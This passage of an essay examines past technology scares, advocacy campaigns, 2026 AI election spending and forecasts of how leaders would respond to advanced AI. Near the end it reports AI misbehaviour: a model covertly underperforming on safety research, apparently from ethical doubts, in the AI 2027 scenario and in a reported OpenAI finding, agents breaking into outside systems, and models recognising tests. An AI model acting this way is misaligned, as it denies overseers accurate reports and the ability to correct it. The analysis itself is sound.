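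Unrepaired systems provide the best evidence on either side. By mid-February 2000, contractors for Medicare, the American health programme for older people, had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099. Officials traced most of them to providers that had not upgraded their computers. The Y2K bug was therefore real, but these failures delayed payments and did not endanger patients.

The repairs probably did prevent serious disruption to banks, payrolls and benefits, where programs used dates constantly. The danger to electricity and telephones was probably much smaller than feared, but nobody could have been confident of this early on. In a letter of February 1999, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) said that it could not predict what would happen on January 1, 2000 because the data did not exist. This lack of data was a good reason for the early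 testing, but a weaker reason for every repair that followed.

### The prevention paradox

The argument lasted because successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed. Whether the repairs worked or there had never been much danger, 1 January 2000 would have been quiet, and the cooperation centre conceded that the full extent of the threat would never be known. This problem is often called the prevention paradox, although the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used the term for a health measure that helps a population a great deal but does little for each person in it.

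Politicians therefore have less to gain from preventing a disaster than from responding to one. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Clinton faced a mild version of this problem with the Y2K bug. CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns* reported his hope that people would remember it as the "last headache of the 20th century", but many came to remember it as a false alarm.

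The paradox means only that the outcome by itself can't show whether a precaution was worthwhile, because someone who spends a fortune on an imaginary danger can point to the same lack of disaster.

### The technopanic argument

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who favours light regulation, argued in a 2013 law review article that fear of new technology follows a recurring pattern. Critics warn that a new technology threatens children, privacy or society. Journalists repeat the worst cases because bad news sells, and politicians propose restrictions. People then adapt, and the fear moves to the next invention. He called these episodes "technopanics", a term others had used for the alarm over sexual predators on social networks. In 2015, Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn of ITIF described a similar cycle of fears about privacy.

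Thierer concluded that governments should usually let people try a technology and deal with harms as they appear. Restrictions do harm that is hard to see, because nobody can observe the benefits of a product that was never sold. He also thought that repeated exaggeration makes people less likely to believe a warning about a serious danger. The three scares in this section give him some support. The 1964 memorandum was wrong about jobs, Drexler said fears of grey goo had distracted people from better questions, and engineers greatly overestimated the danger from embedded chips.

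But a list of technopanics is as selective as a list of scientists who turned out to be right. It includes comic books and video games but leaves out asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs, where the worries were correct. Dealing with harms as they appear also works only if people can still respond after the first serious one, as they could with video games but could not after human extinction.

Even a fair list of similar alarms would give only a base rate, the share that turned out to be real. Evidence about a new alarm can move the estimate a long way from that starting point.

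An example with invented numbers shows how far. Suppose there have been 1,000 alarms about technology and only 50 were real, a base rate of 5%. Suppose also that experts strongly agreed with 80% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones. They would then have agreed with 40 real alarms and 95 false ones. If experts strongly agree about a new alarm, the chance that it is real is

40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%.

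Someone who ignored history and started at 50% would have reached 89%. Starting from the low base rate gives a much lower probability, but it is still six times the base rate.

| Share of past alarms that were real | Experts agreed with real alarms | Experts agreed with false alarms | Chance that the new alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 80% | 40% | 10% |
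| 1% | 80% | 10% | 7% |

The third row shows that expert agreement is much weaker evidence of real danger if experts often agree about false alarms too, perhaps because they read the same papers or depend on the same funders. AI risk is harder to judge than any case in the table, because AI researchers do not strongly agree about the chance of catastrophe.

The choice of past alarms matters just as much. If AI is grouped with the scare over comic books, the base rate of warnings proving right is very low. The rate is higher if AI is grouped with dangers that leading researchers identified in their own field. Within that second group, recombinant DNA and grey goo would lower the rate, and the atomic bomb would raise it.

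A leader also doesn't need to think a disaster is likely before acting. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $100 billion disaster, it is worth buying whenever the chance without it is above 2%. Every row in the table passes this test. A more expensive precaution, such as a long pause in AI development, would need a higher probability or a larger disaster to justify it.

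### Wrong, dealt with, or too early

Places where nobody acted can show whether a scare faded because it was wrong. Automation continued in the 1960s and employment rose anyway, so the memorandum was wrong about that decade. Medicare providers that did not update their computers had failures, so the year 2000 bug was partly a real problem that people fixed. The ozone case is even clearer, because scientists can measure the chlorine that the Montreal Protocol kept out of the atmosphere.

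Experts relaxed about earlier technologies for different reasons. Koskinen's officials became more confident as repairs and tests were completed, which suggests that people were dealing with a problem. Drexler became less worried because he found that manufacturing did not need the dangerous machine. Neither has happened with AI so far, judging by Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind and the AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham.

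A scare can also fade because it came too early. The horses in Leontief's analogy did well for years after the first cars appeared, and an observer in 1910 could have dismissed the danger because a record number of horses were at work. Drexler's warning about replicators was also early if he was right about the physics. I. J. Good was wrong about when an ultraintelligent machine would be built, but that isn't evidence against his argument.

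If governments adopt strict tests for frontier AI and no catastrophe follows, people will probably argue about whether the tests were necessary. Evaluators could make that argument easier to settle by publishing what they found before each release and what the developer then changed. Failures in comparable untested models would also be useful evidence, as the unrepaired computers were in 2000.

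## Advocacy campaigns, past and present

Politicians get little credit for preventing a disaster, so campaigners try to make ignoring the risk politically damaging. The nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s used demonstrations and ballot measures. European opponents of genetically modified food pressured supermarkets, and opponents of nuclear power used courts, local councils and, in Germany, a new political party. Policy later moved in the direction each campaign wanted, but how much the campaigns contributed is still disputed.

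Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, tried to put numbers on their influence, which he defined as

probability of the outcome with protests − probability of the outcome without protests.

Harrison estimated that protests raised the chance of Ronald Reagan's turn towards arms control by 20 to 40 percentage points, and the chance of the treaties that followed by 5 to 15. His figures were 30 to 50 points for Europe's halt on new GM crops and 10 to 30 for Germany's exit from nuclear power. These are informed guesses. He spent only two to four hours on most cases, and he discloses that he has taken part in AI protests. He also looked for technologies that people had managed to restrain, so his cases can't show how often campaigns fail.

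### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 the American arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a freeze in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea was simple enough to put to voters, and it was hard to dismiss as surrender because it bound both sides. On 12 June 1982, during a UN session on disarmament, up to a million people marched in New York to support it. In polls, around seven in ten Americans favoured a freeze, and voters in nine states approved one in referendums.

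The movement had less success when legislators had to give something up. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but later that month it voted to release money for the new MX missile. The Senate set its own version of the resolution aside in October. Perhaps three million people demonstrated in Western Europe that autumn against new American missiles, but NATO began deploying them in November.

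About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, on 20 November 1983. Researchers who surveyed people before and after the broadcast found little change in their views on arms policy, perhaps because most already dreaded nuclear war. The film may have had more effect on Reagan, who saw it in advance at Camp David and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed".

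Reagan told the protesters "I'm with you" in a radio address in April 1982. That autumn, shortly before most of the state referendums, he suggested that the Soviets had manipulated the protesters. Harrison reverses the order, writing that Reagan went from the accusation to "I'm with you". Reagan seems to have been trying to calm the movement and discredit it at the same time, so his speeches are poor evidence that it changed his mind. A private remark that Harrison quotes is better evidence. In 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state that if "things get hotter and hotter" and arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose abolishing all nuclear weapons.

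In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit, partly because Gorbachev listened to anti-nuclear scientists and doctors. The political scientist Beth Fischer puts more weight on Reagan's fear of an accidental war, and points out that he softened his tone in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power. Others think Gorbachev was decisive because he wanted to cut military spending and made most of the concessions.

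The terms of the treaty favour the explanation that credits Gorbachev. Reagan had proposed the same basic bargain in November 1981 and the Soviet leadership had refused it, so the main change by 1987 was that the Soviet Union, under a new leader, accepted. But Reagan had made the offer partly to calm European protests against the missiles, so the protesters probably helped to bring it about. Neither government accepted a freeze, and both went on testing and building other nuclear weapons.

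### Genetically modified crops in Europe

British supermarkets started selling clearly labelled GM tomato purée in 1996, and it sold well at first. That March the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, after years of assurances that beef was safe. This gave shoppers a reason to doubt officials who said a new food was harmless, even though the disease had nothing to do with genetic engineering. The first shipments of American GM soya arrived in Europe the same year, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep made the news in early 1997.

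Environmental groups had been warning about GM crops since the 1980s, with little effect. Then they blocked ships, pulled up trial crops and leafleted shoppers. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. The British frozen-food chain Iceland gave up GM ingredients in 1998, and the other large supermarkets followed within about a year. Several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved. In June 1999 five of them said they would block any new approvals, and the EU approved no GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004.

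This is Harrison's best case, and the one he studied in most depth. The companies had money and lawyers, and the campaigners had no disaster to cite. He concludes that the events that trigger a mass campaign need not be catastrophes. He also concludes that campaigners did better by talking about injustice and naming a villain, the seed company Monsanto, than by talking about risk.

But the protesters' demands cost most Europeans very little. Ordinary soya was available at a similar price, so supermarkets could switch suppliers and advertise the change. American seed companies and farmers bore much of the cost. National governments could also act alone, and a few could hold up a decision for the whole EU. Scientific reviews have since found that approved GM foods are no more dangerous to health than conventional ones, so the campaign's success isn't evidence that its fears were right.

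### Nuclear power

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Most Americans had supported building more nuclear power stations before the accident, but by the early 1980s opponents outnumbered supporters. The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 widened the gap. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978.

Orders for nuclear reactors in the United States had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident and the protests. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, while most of the public still favoured nuclear power. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates were rising and reactors were costing far more than their builders had promised. The number of working reactors rose after the accident, from about 70 in 1979 to more than 110 in 1990, as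 utilities finished the ones they had started.

The effects of cost and protest are hard to separate, because campaigners could raise the cost. Lawsuits and new safety rules delayed half-built plants, and each year of delay added interest. The Shoreham plant on Long Island is the extreme case. After Three Mile Island, federal rules required an evacuation plan, and in 1983 the county government refused to take part in one. The plant closed in 1989 without ever operating commercially, after its owner had spent about $6 billion.

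Harrison credits activists with a partial success in the United States, saying that strict regulation effectively blocks new plants. But two new reactors started up at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, at more than twice the originally estimated cost, which suggests that cost is now at least as large an obstacle as getting approval. Italy, which he lists among the countries that never introduced nuclear power, had several reactors and closed them after a referendum in 1987, the year after Chernobyl. This history supports his argument better than his own account of Italy does.

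Cost explains much less in Germany, where companies had already built the nuclear plants. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the plants' lives, a decision worth about €73 billion in extra profits. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, huge protests broke out, the Greens threatened Merkel's party in state elections, and she reversed the decision within months. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices. Kingdon's theory of policy windows fits this case well. The Greens had opposed nuclear power since they formed in 1980, so when the accident came, the campaign already had members of parliament, a detailed proposal and voters Merkel wanted back.

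### The AI campaigns

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is the largest group campaigning on loss of control over AI. It has more than 35 full-time staff and over 70,000 newsletter subscribers, and more than 30,000 people signed its 2023 pause letter. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI digital coins then valued at about $665 million, so it can afford a long campaign.

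FLI asks a great deal of both companies and governments. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) wanted companies to guarantee that a system was controllable before developing it and again before releasing it. Brakel told governments not to offer AI companies a shield from liability in exchange for accepting inspectors. He also asked governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future US-China deal.

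PauseAI, which started in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful models. It relies on volunteers, and its demonstrations are tiny compared with those of the freeze movement. About 60 people gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. They accused Google of breaking the promises it made in Seoul, by releasing a model before publishing details of its safety tests. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a PauseAI letter making the same complaint. This was a good result for a small group, though the letter demanded much less than a worldwide pause.

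ControlAI works almost entirely through private meetings. Its staff write to British parliamentarians, brief those who agree to meet, and ask them to publicly support binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. More than 100 have done so, about 7% of the roughly 1,450 members of the two houses. Britain still has no such law. In November 2026, Andy Burnham gave a warning about recursive self-improvement that matched what ControlAI had been telling legislators, but he was quoting a letter from his own officials, which is a more direct explanation for the warning than ControlAI's briefings.

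Activists disagree about whether private meetings are enough. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a movement that has mostly worked behind the scenes, though some members would rather copy climate activists and seek broad public support. The article followed OpenAI's November 2025 lockdown of its San Francisco offices over a threat that an activist had purportedly made. PauseAI and the more confrontational Stop AI both condemned violence. A mass movement has less control over who acts in its name, and a single attack could make it much harder for legislators to meet any of these groups.

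Religious and labour organisations have far more members, but most of them want something other than a pause. In May 2025 two American evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to Donald Trump supporting his wish to win the AI race but warning against machines that nobody could control. The American Federation of Teachers, with about 1.8 million members, has helped fund election campaigns against candidates the AI industry supports, but has also accepted money from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft to train teachers to use AI. The Hollywood writers' union won a binding agreement in 2023, after about 11,500 members went on strike for 148 days. The studios agreed not to treat AI as a writer or force writers to use it. The writers could stop production until the studios agreed, whereas PauseAI's volunteers have no comparable way to make a company lose money.

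Opponents of data centres have cost the industry more than any of these groups. They blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects in the second quarter of 2025, more than in all the previous quarters since 2023 together, according to figures from the monitor Data Center Watch cited in *AI is powering Trump's economy, but American voters are getting worried* (Niquette and Cook, 2025). A delayed project may still go ahead, so the figure overstates what the industry has lost. People can oppose a data centre without having an opinion about superintelligence. In Lordstown, Ohio, a developer offered about 120 permanent jobs and $10.8 million for the water system, and the council president said that was too few jobs for so much industrial land.

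### What the industry's money bought in 2026

AI companies and their investors were campaigning too. By late September 2026, they and their executives had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. In 2023, Harrison thought AI companies probably spent less on politics than the biotechnology companies that had spent $140 million on American lobbying between 1998 and 2003. The first total covers donations and the second covers lobbying, but his reassurance is clearly out of date.

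The industry was divided, however. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started in August 2025, wanted light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. According to Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, the network also aimed to punish legislators who push state rules. Public First, a rival network with backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards. The figures below come from Gage (2026), *The AI Factions*, and cover spending for or against federal candidates up to 6 November.

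| | For light regulation | For stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Main groups | Leading the Future | Public First, Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together |
| Large donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million each, the Brockmans jointly) | Anthropic's staff, other technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors |
| Spending | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |
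| General election | Lost its three main competitive races | Public First's Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost; all ten candidates the other two groups opposed lost |

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives a somewhat higher total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic also gave $40 million to a non-profit connected with Public First, on the condition that the money not go to elections. On either count, the advocates of stricter rules were not short of money, and a good part of it came from people who build frontier AI.

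The largest fight was over Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's law on frontier AI and ran in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry had shown that it could help defeat a legislator, but the winner was not an opponent of regulation.

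After that the industry became more cautious. By late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how backing safe candidates inflates a win record. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, but its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite and only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

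Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive race. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The network had just over $20 million left and promised to return in 2028.

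These results are weak evidence that voters punished the industry for its views on AI. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, as Gage points out, so most Republicans in close races would probably have lost anyway. Consistent with this, the Republicans backed by Public First wanted stricter AI rules and mostly lost too. In Florida's 25th district, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future, beat a Republican backed by Public First. Party evidently mattered more there than which AI network backed the candidate.

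Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans then known to have lost were AI "boosters". That count is informative only when compared with the share of boosters among Republicans who held similar seats. An NBC exit poll, which Gage cites, found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This and the Republican pollster's finding that AI drove 1% of votes can both be true, because voters can call many issues a major factor and let another one decide, and because the NBC question combined AI with data centres.

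### What the campaigns had going for them

| Campaign | Demand | Allies | Visible target | Cost to opponents | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze | Both superpowers stop testing, making and deploying | Churches, doctors, many Democrats | New missiles | A military build-up | During high Cold War tension |
| GM crops in Europe | No GM food in shops, no new approvals | Farmers, consumer and religious groups, Green ministers | Monsanto and food on shelves | Small for shops, large for seed companies | Before European farmers relied on them |
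| Nuclear power in Germany | Close the reactors | Greens, Social Democrats | Named power stations | About €73 billion in expected profits | Just after Fukushima |
| AI safety groups | From safety reports to a halt on self-improvement | Scientists, some legislators and AI company staff | AI companies and their heads | From very little to the lead in AI | After the 2026 break-ins |
| Data centre opponents | No data centre here | Local voters of both parties | A building site | Delay, or a move elsewhere | Usually before construction |

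The AI safety groups are not obviously worse off than the earlier campaigners. They have the support of well-known scientists, more money than most protest movements, and real incidents to cite. Their main disadvantage is that no local institution can grant what they want. A supermarket could drop GM soya and a county could refuse to plan an evacuation, but only the AI companies and a few governments, including those of the US and China, can limit the training of a frontier model.

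The AI groups' demands also vary so much that a politician can satisfy one group without helping another. The nuclear freeze movement made the same demand in every state. Among the AI groups, PauseAI wants a treaty, FLI wants licences and a halt to self-improvement, and Public First would let companies keep developing AI under binding rules. A range of demands can help if the ambitious ones make the modest ones look reasonable, but it also lets a government pass a reporting law and say it has responded.

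Timing may be a bigger problem for AI protests. Harrison describes a Harvard project on cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, which planned a test flight in northern Sweden in 2021. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people, objected, and Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold about a month later. Universities are sensitive to such pressure and had little money at stake. Harrison infers that the best time for AI protests might have been the 2010s, when universities still dominated the research. By that reasoning, campaigners would now do best to target practices that companies have not yet built into their business. Full automation of AI research may still be one of these, though perhaps not for long.

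### Party politics and the wish to race

A campaign that wins over one party can alienate the other. According to Gage, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together want to make AI money politically toxic and make the Democrats the party that stands up to it. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor count of more than 130 federal and governors' races in which Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Republicans who lost to candidates running such advertisements have a reason to see AI safety as a Democratic cause.

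So far the parties are divided mostly over data centres. Newsweek scored every member of Congress on AI from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), and the parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Steve Bannon and other Trump supporters also want to rein in AI. But super PAC money may already be dividing the parties further. According to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026), AI-sceptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats, while pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats.

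A partisan law is also easier to undo, as Biden's executive order was. The freeze is a more encouraging precedent. Democrats adopted it in 1984 and their candidate lost 49 states, yet three years later Reagan signed the missile treaty, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. As a Republican, Reagan could reassure conservatives in a way that a Democrat could not. If the same holds for AI, campaigners need some Republicans who can support strict rules without appearing to change sides, so Public First's losses among Republicans matter more than its wins among Democrats.

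Campaigners could also make leaders want to race, as Einstein's letter did in 1939. But there is little evidence that AI campaigners have caused a race. Putin was talking about ruling the world through AI in 2017, before PauseAI or ControlAI existed, and the companies had commercial reasons to compete. Campaigners have more likely added some force to an argument that governments were already making.

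Harrison argues that public opposition can sometimes limit weapons programmes despite military rivalry. Sweden was able to build nuclear weapons by the late 1950s but gave up its programme in 1968, after public opinion and the ruling party had turned against it. In Kazakhstan, then part of the Soviet Union, protesters led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989, and the test site closed two years later. However, neither country was giving up a lead over its main rival. Sweden's leaders thought a small arsenal might draw the country into a war, and Kazakhstan received American money and technical help to give up the weapons it had inherited.

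The wording of a demand matters more in the United States and China. The nuclear freeze was popular because it would have bound both superpowers, but Reagan could still object that it would lock in a Soviet advantage. Leading the Future's donors similarly argue that regulation helps China. Aguirre's demand that every country act immediately is open to the same objection, because some country has to go first. Brakel's request for verification hardware is a better answer to it, since a government could fund the research now without slowing its own companies.

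## Predictions of how leaders would respond, checked against events

Campaigners and their opponents both rely on guesses about how leaders will behave as AI becomes more powerful. Some people published such guesses years ago, and a few gave dates, so the guesses can be compared with events.

### Muehlhauser's question

Luke Muehlhauser was running MIRI when he wrote *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (Muehlhauser, 2013), which asks whether elites would handle the creation of human-level AI well without special efforts by people worried about it. He gave an argument for hope and credited its basic structure to the researcher Carl Shulman.

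1. Visible signs will probably precede human-level AI, because performance in fields such as speech and vision mostly improves smoothly.
2. If elites see the signs, they will probably take safety measures, as they did about asteroids. Self-interest may help more than it does with climate change.
3. If they take measures, these will be good enough. Leaders can find the best experts through simple signals such as Nobel prizes, and early AI systems can help make later ones safe.

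Muehlhauser took little comfort from this. He pointed out that elites had mishandled the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War, often with plenty of warning. He saw a more than 10% chance of no visible signs and thought the safety measures would probably be insufficient. On those estimates, the argument would have less than a 45% chance of holding (0.9 × 0.5), even if the second step were certain. In his follow-up that June, *Elites and AI* (2013), he answered his question with "probably not".

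Those who replied disagreed about how rational powerful people are. Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the most powerful people tend to be the most rational, and that information about the danger would keep spreading. Others answered that politicians often gain by sincerely believing convenient falsehoods. One commenter asked whether AI would resemble CFCs, which governments could ban cheaply; carbon dioxide, which has a known but expensive remedy; or hacking, which everyone wants to stop but nobody knows how to.

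The cryptographer Wei Dai made the most specific prediction. He expected rewards, punishments and similar methods to work on weaker AI systems but fail on much more capable ones. The early success would give elites a false sense of security. When the methods failed, elites might attempt a "last-minute scramble" to slow AI down, probably too late.

Thirteen years later, the first step of the hopeful argument looks right, because AI's progress has been very visible. The second is partly right, because governments have founded institutes and the European Union has passed a law. It is too early to judge the third, but Nobel prizes have been a weaker signal than Muehlhauser assumed. Geoffrey Hinton won one in 2024, and the US government still rejects global rules. The autumn of 2026 resembles the last-minute scramble Wei Dai predicted, but whether it was last-minute will only be clear afterwards.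 These predictions had no dates, so they could not clearly fail.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now invests in AI, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In its chapter *The Project*, he forecast that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and that some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to approve trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He did not think this required formal nationalisation, and suggested that the companies might work with the Pentagon much as Boeing does.

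A commission that advises Congress on China soon endorsed the idea, formally recommending a "Manhattan Project" for such AI, as *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes. But no such project existed in mid-2026, when *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) graded the forecast "open".

Events since then are mixed evidence for Aschenbrenner's predictions. The June shutdown of two Anthropic models was the kind of abrupt intervention he expected, but Anthropic and the Pentagon were fighting in court instead of merging their work. Donald Trump was also interested in a public stake in AI companies. According to News Times' *AI job loss scare looms over American politics* (2026), he told reporters on 5 June that Americans would like AI better if they could benefit from its success. The profit sharing he was talking about would give the government an interest in faster growth,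 but would not by itself give it control of the research.

Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast was more accurate than it first seemed. *How did Leopold do?* (March 2026), an evaluation written largely by Claude, called revenue his clearest miss, because it was no more than $60 billion a year and he had predicted $100 billion by mid-2026. But Benjamin Todd calculated in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. Revenue therefore reached the level he predicted at roughly the time he predicted, though the government project has not started.

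### The "AI 2027" scenario

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. They called 2027 the most likely single year for AI to reach general human ability, but their median estimates were somewhat later, so if AI doesn't reach it in 2027, that is only weak evidence against their forecast.

In the AI 2027 scenario, leaders become alarmed before the public does, and mostly in secret. In February 2027, AI moves from fifth to second on the US administration's list of priorities because of its value for hacking. By August, officials are quietly considering the possible terms of an arms control treaty, though they prefer to extend their lead over China. In October, a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that the best model at OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional leading AI company, may be working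 against the company. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The government then joins a committee that oversees OpenBrain.

Foreign leaders have acted earlier than in the story but asked for less. In September 2026, more than a year before the fictional summits, twenty-two of them called for compulsory testing but did not request a pause. In the story, Britain's institute is still uninformed in May 2027, whereas the real institute had already supplied the evidence for Andy Burnham's warning.

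The leak may also prove unnecessary. The fictional model secretly does poor work on some safety research. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The cause may be quite different from the one in the story, since the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. But OpenAI published the finding itself, and no public uproar on the scale of the one in the story followed.

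In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Kokotajlo and his colleagues found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario. At that speed, the events the scenario sets in October 2027 would happen around February 2029. They have since concluded that progress is speeding up.

### Forecasts of what people would tell Gallup

The 20% figure is easy to check because Gallup asks the question every month. Gallup's technology category stood at 1% in October 2026, so reaching 20% a year later would require very fast growth, with the share doubling about every 2.8 months.

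Forecasters have overestimated before how many Americans would name technology as the top problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analysed a survey of 421 people from the end of 2024. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the top problem by the end of 2025, and the result was about 0.6%. They underestimated revenue, expecting three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion a year when the companies reached $30.4 billion. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus came closer on the poll question, estimating 1.15% in *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*.

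Metaculus also has a question about January 2028, *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*, which opened in June 2025. Its forecast was 11.7% in one reading and 19.3% in another. Even the lower figure would require the share to double about every four months.

Such growth is possible after a shock. In October 2001, 46% of Americans named terrorism as the top problem, and hardly anyone had named it before the attacks of 11 September. But the scenario's shock is a newspaper story about a memo, and the share naming technology stayed at 1% or less after the real break-ins of 2026. People who follow AI closely probably overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it.

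| Prediction | Due | Evidence by early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of Americans name technology as the top problem (Epoch AI's survey) | End of 2025 | About 0.6% | Too high |
| Key AI breakthroughs leak to China (Aschenbrenner) | June 2026 | No public proof, but a theft could stay secret | Date passed, cannot be scored |
| China begins to nationalise AI research (*AI 2027*) | Mid-2026 | DeepSeek and Qwen were still rivals in mid-2026 | Apparently wrong |
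| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington (*AI 2027*) | End of 2026 | July's nationwide protests were about data centres | A few weeks left |
| A frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself (Aschenbrenner) | About 2026–27 | AI agents broke into several outside systems | Mostly right |
| 20% of Americans name AI as the top problem (*AI 2027*) | October 2027 | 1% in October 2026 | Open, far off |
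| 11.7% or 19.3% name AI or technology (Metaculus) | January 2028 | 1% in October 2026 | Open, far off |
| A US government project (Aschenbrenner) | 2027–28 | None, and the leading companies still compete | Open |

The prediction of a leak comes from Axios' summary, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), which quotes a warning that one would happen within 12 to 24 months. Some of the other dates are also approximate. Too few of the predictions have come due to judge which forecasters understand politicians best.

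FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expected superhuman coding systems to take longer than Kokotajlo and Lifland predicted, partly because it thought governments would intervene. A year later, one of its forecasters found many of the scenario's predictions "scarily close" to reality. The main government intervention so far removed two models for less than three weeks, which probably did not delay AI research much.

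### Will attention come in time?

People who expect leaders to respond in time think AI's capabilities and harms will become too obvious to ignore. Aschenbrenner's main example is Covid. He recalls that in late February 2020 almost nobody took the virus seriously, and New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down, and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Muehlhauser quoted, expected something more gradual. He thought each problem in controlling AI would follow slightly easier ones with slightly smaller consequences, so people would have practice and a strong commercial reason to solve it.

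Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are also hopeful about this. In *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, on the book's website, they collect worried remarks by American politicians from both parties and argue that the main obstacle is getting people to understand the threat. The polls give some reason to doubt that this is the main obstacle, because far more voters think AI is likely to cause extinction than rank it among their top issues.

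The Covid example supports the claim that governments can change course quickly, but it is poor evidence that they do so in time. By mid-March 2020 the virus had spread across the country, and officials could only limit the damage. A similarly late response would help little if the first unmistakable sign of danger were an AI system that nobody could stop. Governments facing Covid could also use lockdowns, a very old remedy, whereas nobody knows how to make the most capable models reliably do what their developers intend.

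Signs of danger may also stay hidden. In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain keeps its strongest models internal, so the public argues about weaker ones. Real models increasingly show signs of recognising when they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour less reassuring. Wei Dai worried that methods of control would work until the moment they mattered most, and that the long run of safe releases before then would make leaders less careful.

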